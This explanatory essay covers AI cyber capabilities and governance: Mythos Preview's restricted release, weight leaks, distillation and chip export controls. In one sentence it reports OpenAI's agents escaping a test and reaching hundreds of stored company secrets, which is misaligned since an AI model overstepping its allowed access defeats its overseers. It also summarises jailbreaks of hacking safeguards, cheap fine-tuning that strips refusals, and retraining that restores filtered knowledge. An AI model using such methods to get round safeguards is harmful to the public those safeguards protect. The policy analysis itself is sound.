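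Competitors caught up quickly by some measures. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the simulated break-in in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, and AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the model's hacking safeguards.

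Part of this apparent tie arose because the first tests used an early copy of Mythos Preview, while the partners had received a stronger one. When AISI tested a newer copy, it completed the break-in in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Chance could explain that difference, but the newer copy also completed a second, harder simulation three times, which no other model had done. Epoch AI put GPT-5.5 about three months ahead of the trend and about four months behind Mythos Preview, though the two estimates are uncertain enough to overlap.

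If the older trend had continued, the best models would have reached Mythos Preview's level at building attacks around November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. That is close to Anthropic's forecast of six to 12 months. Most of that lead came from Anthropic having built a better model than anyone else. The restriction only determined who could use the lead, and it let defenders use it first.

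The public restriction on models of this class lasted nine weeks. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5 to everyone and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Anthropic credited months of work on them, and it had doubled the staff on the problem in the month before the launch. Even so, the two statements are awkward to reconcile.

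Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that only a small group of defenders got the version of Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, so the model's release did not end the control on hacking. From June, the public could use a model of this class for writing and programming, but the delay in its use for building attacks depended on how well the safeguards held.

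When the Amazon researchers' jailbreak led to the export order, Anthropic defended itself with much the same argument that AISLE had used against it. Anthropic pointed out that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a later relative of one of the models in AISLE's test, could find the same vulnerabilities. In each case, the argument is sound for the particular task, because if a cheap model can already do something, keeping a better model from doing it protects nobody. The argument does not carry over to harder tasks, and the benchmarks suggest that building complete attacks was one of them.

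AISLE also raised a different objection in response to the order. Anthropic's partners abroad lost access along with everyone else, and Fort argued that no country should let its cyber defences depend on one American company. This warning is reasonable, but it concerns the harm a restriction can do to defenders, and it would hold even if the restriction stopped every attacker.

As with a cracked game, the length of the delay matters less than how much harm it prevents, which here depends on how many flaws are repaired. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them, or 14 percent. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. According to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith,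 2026), the company had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects and knew of repairs to 97.

Those counts come from early in the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic expected many more repairs to follow, but acknowledged that the shortage of people to make them was a problem. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that own their code, such as Mozilla, moved faster, and business customers using the public model Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The restriction therefore probably helped large software companies a good deal and volunteer projects much less, because the volunteer projects had only a few overworked people to make repairs in the extra time.

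Restricting Mythos Preview seems to have given defenders little extra time against skilled teams looking for flaws, and a few months against people who needed a model to build the attack for them. Nobody has counted the attacks it prevented. The lack of a disaster after GPT-5.5's release is only weak evidence that the fears were exaggerated, because the best public model available to attackers was still less capable than the one defenders were using.

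A company that restricts its own model can delay access to similar capabilities only until another developer catches up. Restrictions that cover several companies could last longer, and there were signs of one by the end of June. DW reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic opened its programme to applications from security professionals, with three levels of access. None of these access lists can control the use of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

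## Leaked and altered model weights

Events since 2023 are strong evidence that nobody can recall model weights after their release, and that anyone who has the weights can remove their safeguards. They are much weaker evidence that no developer can keep weights secret in the first place. Many people combine these three claims and conclude that nobody can govern weights at all, reasoning that weights are files and anyone can copy a file for almost nothing.

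### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. The company sent the weights only to researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the model was soon easy to get through several torrents. People downloading a torrent pass pieces of the file to one another, so a company or court has no central server to shut down.

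Nobody knows whether the leaker wanted to prove a point. The closest thing to a staged demonstration came after the leak, when someone used Meta's own code repository to ask the company to add the torrent link.

Meta could not get the files back. Three months later, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal complained that its vetting seemed to have been minimal and that the model was now available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight" (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). In July, Meta dropped the restriction for the next version, Llama 2, which almost anyone could download and use commercially. It is unclear how much the leak influenced that decision, since Meta had commercial reasons to want its models widely used.

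Some developers then used the leaker's method to release their own models. The French company Mistral released a model in September 2023 by posting a torrent link on Twitter, and Elon Musk's xAI used a torrent for Grok-1 in March 2024. These releases broke no control, but the files are just as impossible to recall as leaked ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that once a model's weights are released, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve the safeguards on every copy or withdraw the model. People still need powerful computers to run a large model, and many rent them from hosting companies that governments can regulate. But a serious criminal or a foreign state can avoid those companies. Most controls therefore have to take effect before the release, which makes the decision to release more important.

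### Removing the safeguards

The sceptics are right that safeguards on released weights cannot be enforced. A company that hosts its own model can screen its inputs and outputs with classifiers, but anyone with a copy can run it without them. The remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which further training can undo. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the refusals from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Hobbyists now routinely publish "uncensored" copies of open-weight models, so most users do not need to retrain a model themselves.

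Recent models are no better protected. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task when AISI tested it, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits.

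This is much stronger evidence than a screenshot of a jailbroken chatbot, because different teams have removed safeguards from many models by several methods.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals only exposes information already in its weights, so some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology text that could help somebody make a weapon. The models kept their general abilities but did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to restore that knowledge, whereas a few hundred steps often defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training.

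Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the ten thousand steps of retraining would take about ten hours on one high-end chip and cost around $50. This assumes the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

Maiwald's group, which includes AISI researchers, ran a similar experiment on models that learn from proteins instead of text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein. The group trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some on all the data and some with viral proteins filtered out. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but 99 percent as much on other proteins.

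The group then retrained the filtered models on the proteins it had left out. This restored the lost performance, at a cost of no more than about $80 even for the largest model. A standard rule of thumb puts the computation needed to train a model at six times its parameters times its training tokens. For the largest model that is

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3.15 × 10^11) ≈ 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP

and the repair took at most 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 0.4 percent as much.

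The filter's average effect also hid large differences between viruses. The filter worsened mutation prediction mostly for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

An attacker needs more than $80, because they also have to find the data and learn to use it. That should stop some amateurs. But one skilled person could restore a model and publish the result, which would bring back the problem of "break once, break everywhere". O'Brien's group also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Filtering probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at programming already has much of what a hacker needs.

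Maiwald and colleagues mention one way to remove dangerous knowledge from a public model without losing it for everybody. A developer can train the model so that this knowledge sits in a small group of parameters, then delete those parameters from the public copy. Trusted users could still have the complete version.

### Keeping weights secret

People often cite LLaMA as proof that weights always leak. But Meta had sent complete copies to outside researchers, and the number of people who hold a file matters a great deal. Suppose that 1,000 people each have a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is

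1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.99996

so a leak is practically certain even though nearly all of them are trustworthy. With ten people, the chance is just under 10 percent. A leak from a large, loosely supervised group is what one would expect whether or not a careful company can keep a secret.

The standard way to describe how carefully a company protects its model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and judged which attackers could manage each, according to a piece of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. From this they defined five security levels.

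| Security level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | The most capable states when the weights are a top priority |

Developers do not publish their security levels, so the speaker in *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, could give only a personal estimate. The speaker also said that some weights were still on researchers' own laptops, although this was likely to become rarer.

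Model weights are harder to steal when the files are large. If a model's weights take up one terabyte (10^12 bytes) and the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers holding them to one megabyte (10^6 bytes) a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to copy them over the network. The company could spot the traffic in that time. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. Such a limit could not have protected LLaMA, because Meta was sending the files out itself.

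Model weights have certainly leaked from smaller companies. In October 2022 intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which runs a writing and image-generation service, and its image models soon appeared on file-sharing networks. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

By late 2026 no leading developer seems to have confirmed the theft of its best model's weights, but there have been other serious breaches. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024 with passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but those secrets concerned Google's chips and data centres. In July 2026 OpenAI's own AI agents broke out of a test and, according to International Business Times'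 *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), reached hundreds of stored secrets in the company's systems. These secrets are usually passwords and access keys, which an intruder might use to get further in.

The absence of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence of good security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an intelligence agency would have strong reasons to keep a theft secret. That secrecy also means a theft by an agency would do a different kind of harm from a leak by torrent. The agency's government would gain a powerful model, but criminals would not get it unless the agency lost control of its copy.

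Rivals can also learn how to build a similar model even if the weights stay secure. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are spread across documents, code and people's heads. A researcher can reveal some of them in a short conversation.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model and trains a weaker one on them. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Disputes arise when a company distills a rival's model in violation of its terms of use.

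Distillation can start with little data. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model. Reuters found this example while reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters also concluded that distillation can pass on selected skills but not everything a leading model can do.

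In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, made through a total of about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

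Anthropic later told two senators that Alibaba had done the same between April and June, using about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges, Tom's Hardware reported. In a joint warning in September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

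Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot see the account records it relies on. But its figures are specific, and it says other companies saw the same behaviour on their own systems.

Distillation is in one respect easier to detect than a jailbreak, because a jailbreaker may need only one answer, while a distiller usually wants a great many, and thousands of similar questions from linked accounts stand out. Anthropic has built detectors for such patterns, shares what it finds with other companies, and checks the identity of some types of customer more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. If Anthropic is right about the Alibaba campaign, these measures evidently did not stop it, since it began over a month after Anthropic announced them. The campaign's fake accounts averaged about 1,150 exchanges each,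 compared with about 670 in the earlier campaigns, so either the accounts were lasting longer or the distillers were using them more heavily.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, offers the simpler explanation that Z.ai is very good at building models. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges also look too few to explain most of what its models can do, although it may have collected more from other American companies.

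### How far behind the open models are

The gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones puts a rough limit on what secrecy can achieve. Estimates of the gap vary by evaluator. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks it over time. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models on nine benchmarks, some private, and later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, combines results from 17 benchmarks.

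| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best since January | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best available | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Best available | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
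| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Open models look better on public benchmarks, probably because developers can train for questions they have seen. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so its figure of eight months deserves more weight. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also finds closed models more reliable in practice than open ones with similar scores.

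All these figures compare today's best open model with past closed models, but defenders need to know how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. That lead may differ from past ones after a sudden advance such as Claude Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its July figure did not predict how soon open models would match that model.

Kimi K3 shows why it is hard to say when an open model has caught up with closed ones. It completed AISI's simulated company break-in in one of ten attempts. Moonshot released it 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the test, and planned to publish the weights within two weeks. If one completion counts as catching up, the closed models' lead lasted about three months. But the best closed models completed the break-in in six or seven of ten attempts. On a separate test of exploit-building, they took full control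 of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain this weakness, because a model that learns from another's answers can pick up its common skills and miss the rarer ones. American models also refuse many requests for exploits, so there may have been fewer of these answers to copy.

### What the delay is worth

AISI values the gap because it gives defenders time to prepare, and six months is useful for that but short. Large software companies can probably fix far more in that time than volunteer projects can, as with Mythos Preview.

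A repair also has to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates containing them went out. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can use a fix in open-source software to locate the flaw, and a freely available model can now help them exploit it. Defenders will therefore benefit less from the delay unless they also deliver updates faster.

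Supporters of open weights object that this leaves out how open models help defenders. When intruders from OpenAI's test reached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI replied that this was overstated, because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

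Delangue's example shows that defenders can benefit, but the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain. Other benefits are better established, and AISI lists several, though it is not enthusiastic about unrestricted release. Users can run an open-weight model without sending private data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and pay only for the computing. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to weights. No company or government can take away a model that users have downloaded. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, every customer lost access to it, while people who had downloaded an open-weight model could keep using it.

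These benefits are large for most models, and the case against release is strong only for models with dangerous abilities that are not already available elsewhere. Identifying those models requires testing before release. The White House has a voluntary scheme for reviewing the hacking abilities of some closed models, but The Next Web reported that the scheme did not yet cover open ones. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which the US government cannot order to hold back a release. It has instead tried to limit the chips those companies train on.

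## A Huawei phone, DeepSeek and the chip export rules

Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, first defined those chips by how fast they compute and exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, then made the H800 for China, which computed as fast as its best chip at the time, the H100, but had slower connections to other chips. Nvidia could sell the H800 until October 2023, when BIS dropped connection speed from the definition, as Access Partnership's *Access Alert* describes. Other rules restrict the machines that make advanced chips and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that most AI chips need.

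Descriptions of the rules' purpose range from delay to complete denial. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says one aim is to "choke off" China's access to the future of AI. Another CSIS paper, *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, describes the controls more modestly, as a tool to slow China down. Three weeks before the first rules, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible", which is a goal of delay and scale.

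The aim of the rules has since become less clear. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200, a better chip than the H100, and began judging applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) criticised the "mixed signals" about what Washington wanted. One advanced chip made in China is enough to refute a claim of complete denial, but showing that rules meant to preserve a lead have failed requires a count of the chips.

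### The phone that went on sale during Raimondo's visit

The United States put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, on a trade blacklist in 2019. On 29 August 2023, Huawei began selling a phone called the Mate 60 Pro while Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary responsible for the controls, was visiting China. Huawei did not say what processor was inside. TechInsights, a company that takes electronics apart, found that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, had made the processor with a 7-nanometre process. The number is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. Some of the press read the result as a defeat for the sanctions, as in Quartz's *A new Huawei phone has defeated US chip sanctions again*.

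The China analyst Bill Bishop called the launch an "orchestrated snub to Raimondo", and ChinaTalk's *Huawei’s Breakthrough* (2023) agreed. Fortune's *Why Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei smartphone ‘incredibly disturbing’* (2023) treated the timing as a coincidence. No direct evidence of a plan seems to have emerged. Huawei must have started making the chips months before the phone went on sale, but Washington announced the visit only about a week before the sale. At most, Huawei chose the launch date to fit the visit. It also had a commercial reason to get ahead of Apple, which launched a new iPhone on 12 September.

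The publicity afterwards was more obviously staged. According to Global Voices' *In China, questions remain ahead of Huawei's launch of Mate 60* (2023), Huawei did not formally launch the phone until 25 September. Before then, it advertised heavily under a hashtag meaning "leading by a long shot", and Chinese social media users made Raimondo the phone's mock spokesperson.

China could not buy extreme ultraviolet machines, the most advanced chipmaking equipment, but the phone proved that SMIC could make a 7-nanometre chip for a commercial product without them. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* identifies the process as SMIC's second 7-nanometre generation. TechInsights had found a first-generation chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022, before the export rules existed, so SMIC had not acquired the basic ability in defiance of them.

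Raimondo told Congress in September that she was "upset" but had no evidence that China could make such chips "at scale", as Toh, in *US says it has no evidence that Huawei can make advanced smartphones*, reported for CNN. This was too reassuring about phones, since Huawei went on to sell millions of them. It was closer to the truth about AI chips, which are much larger and therefore harder to make. If defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, the share of working chips is roughly

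Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that D is 0.2 per square centimetre, an invented figure. About 82 percent of phone-sized chips of 1 square centimetre would work, but only 26 percent of chips of 6.65 square centimetres, roughly the size of each of the two computing parts in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. Huawei shrank those parts to about 4 square centimetres in 2026, which would raise the share to 45 percent, and Epoch AI thinks this was probably the reason.

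SMIC does not publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 percent of Huawei's AI chips worked, twice the share of a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* only assumes a yield of under 50 percent, for a calculation. According to the forecasts in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make millions of AI chips a year even at such yields.

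Memory has become the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, but that only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, each far more powerful on average. In total computing power, Huawei's output comes to less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

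### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released a language model called V3 and put its training cost at about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to work through problems step by step. R1 did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests. A week later Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and many commentators said that the chip controls had failed.

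DeepSeek got its figure by multiplying computing time by an assumed rental price:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

That figure covers V3's final training run. DeepSeek's technical report stated that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs. It also excluded salaries, chip purchases, and the further training that produced R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history.

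DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia could legally sell to China for most of 2023. V3 is therefore poor evidence of what a Chinese developer could do under the stricter rule of October 2023. It is better evidence against the earlier rule, which relied on slow connections between chips to discourage their use in large training runs. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips, and the run took less than two months.

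V3 was an advance in efficiency. It matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests, with about one-eleventh of the chip-hours for training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly what the industry's usual rate of improvement would predict. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, but a comparison with models of the same age would still have been less dramatic than the headlines.

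DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, regarded the controls as an obstacle. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also estimated that Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because their methods and data were less efficient. V3 presumably closed part of that gap five months later, but DeepSeek was still short of chips.

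### Reasoning models for the price of a dinner

In early 2025, small teams announced reasoning models that they had trained for very little money. Researchers at Berkeley trained Sky-T1 for less than $450. A group led from Stanford trained s1 for under $50, in 26 minutes on 16 H100s, using 1,000 questions with worked answers from a Google model. Limits on chips looked pointless if $50 was enough to train a rival to o1.

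Both teams had started from Qwen2.5-32B, a model that Alibaba had already trained and released. By the usual rule of thumb, training its 32 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so the Stanford group's run used at most

16 chips × 1,560 seconds × 10^15 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP

or about one part in 140,000. Nor did these figures include the cost of the Google model that wrote the answers. The starting model could already solve about 84 percent of the problems on a standard mathematics test, and the extra training raised that to 93 percent. On a harder competition exam the gain was much larger, from about 27 to 57 percent.

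Another Berkeley project, TinyZero, reproduced part of R1's method for under $30 without copying a stronger model's answers. It also started from an Alibaba model, a small one, and trained it to solve one kind of number puzzle.

These replicas showed that adding a skill to an existing model is cheap, which is a serious problem for any rule that covers only the last stage of training. But they are not evidence that anyone can produce the starting model cheaply, and chip controls mainly target the companies that train such models.

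### Why efficiency weakens a fixed threshold

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule of thumb, V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of that, because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor g every year, a model that needs C today will need only

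C ÷ g^t

after t years. With g = 3, an invented but plausible figure, an ability that now takes 10^25 FLOP will take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years. A threshold that never moves will then miss models as capable as the ones its drafters wanted to catch.

Counting the computation has also become harder. In an article written with people from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, used to account for 90 to 99 percent of the total. Developers now get large gains from later stages. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48 percent for GPT-4o, and the additional training probably took less than a tenth as much computation as GPT-4o's first stage. When a small model learns from a larger one, regulators typically count only the small model's training. Tools such as web search can improve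 a finished model without further training.

One reply is that efficiency also helps whoever has more chips. Suppose an American company has ten times as many chips as a Chinese one, and both learn a method that triples what each chip can do. The American company still has ten times the effective computing power. DeepSeek published its methods, so its rivals could use them too. Epoch AI expects the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most on computation, so a threshold can still pick out models that deserve a closer look. Legislators can also revise the number, although according to the article, this probably won't be enough while the training process keeps changing.

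This is a good defence of export controls meant to keep a lead. It is a weaker defence of a threshold meant to catch dangerous models, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if a better one exists. In the invented example, with methods tripling efficiency each year and neither company buying chips, the Chinese company would reach the American company's present level in about two years. Open-weight models, many of the best of them Chinese, have trailed closed ones by only months. This suggests copying, good engineering and access to more chips than the rules intended have made up much of the difference.

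### Models trained wholly on Chinese chips

Huawei gave its own demonstration, using chips it had designed. In April 2025 its researchers described Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters that they had trained on 8,192 Ascend chips. Its size and its 13.2 trillion training tokens imply about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, three times as much as DeepSeek's V3. The researchers reported that it beat Llama 3.1 405B, then nine months old, on many tests. In January 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-Image, a much smaller image generator that it had trained from start to finish on Huawei hardware.

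Pangu Ultra disproves the claim that nobody can train a large model without Nvidia. It doesn't show how much the restriction hindered Huawei, which would depend on how many runs failed and what the same job would have taken on Nvidia chips. Huawei is also an unusually skilled user of its own chips, so its success may not carry over to other developers. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and badly documented, and predicts that developers will continue to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

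A "Chinese chip" may also contain foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found computing parts made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports an estimate that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million of the TSMC parts by getting around the export controls. Some of Huawei's apparent independence therefore came from a different kind of evasion and depended on a stock that would run out.

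### Counting smuggled chips

Chip smuggling is much better evidence about the export rules than a phone launch. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 H100s into China, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total.

The estimate combines two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk, are somewhat lower but well within the interval. The three estimates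 are not fully independent, since all rely partly on the same dealer figures. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 80 percent.

US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. Most of the allegations in Epoch AI's count remain unproven, though a much smaller case involving 1,776 H100s ended in a plea deal.

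Black-market prices are a rare direct measure of what evasion costs. In one reported deal, chips with a list price of $180 million sold for $230 million, and in another, chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million. Paying double halves the number of chips a buyer can get for the same money. This hardly hinders a laboratory that needs eight chips, but it is a substantial handicap for a company that needs tens of thousands.

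The next table puts the main estimates on one scale. The total for China comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, whose author is confident of it only to within a factor of ten. A ChinaTalk colleague who counted demand instead of supply reached nearly the same number. The other figures come from Epoch AI.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's worldwide production in 2026 | 23 million |
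| All computing power available to China, including some rented abroad | about 2.8 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled into China through 2025 | 660,000 |
| Huawei's yearly production by 2028 with only Chinese-made HBM | about 1 million |

Smuggling added a lot to China's AI computing power but only slightly changed the balance between China and the rest of the world. The central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time. Although many chips got past the controls, China still appears to have ended up with far fewer than its companies would otherwise have bought.

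### Renting what you cannot buy

Until late 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent the same chips lawfully in another country. King (2026) estimated in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60 percent to China's computing power. This was a gap in the rule, so it is little evidence of whether officials could enforce a rule that covered renting.

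BIS introduced an interim final rule on 19 November 2026, saying it wanted to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of smuggling.

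BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

At the speed per chip of DeepSeek's original run, 760 chips would take about five months to repeat V3's final training. The rule therefore allows enough chips to train a model that was impressive in 2024, but not to train one of the largest models of 2026 in a reasonable time. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group. A developer could rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres, but would then have to train a single model over ordinary internet connections.

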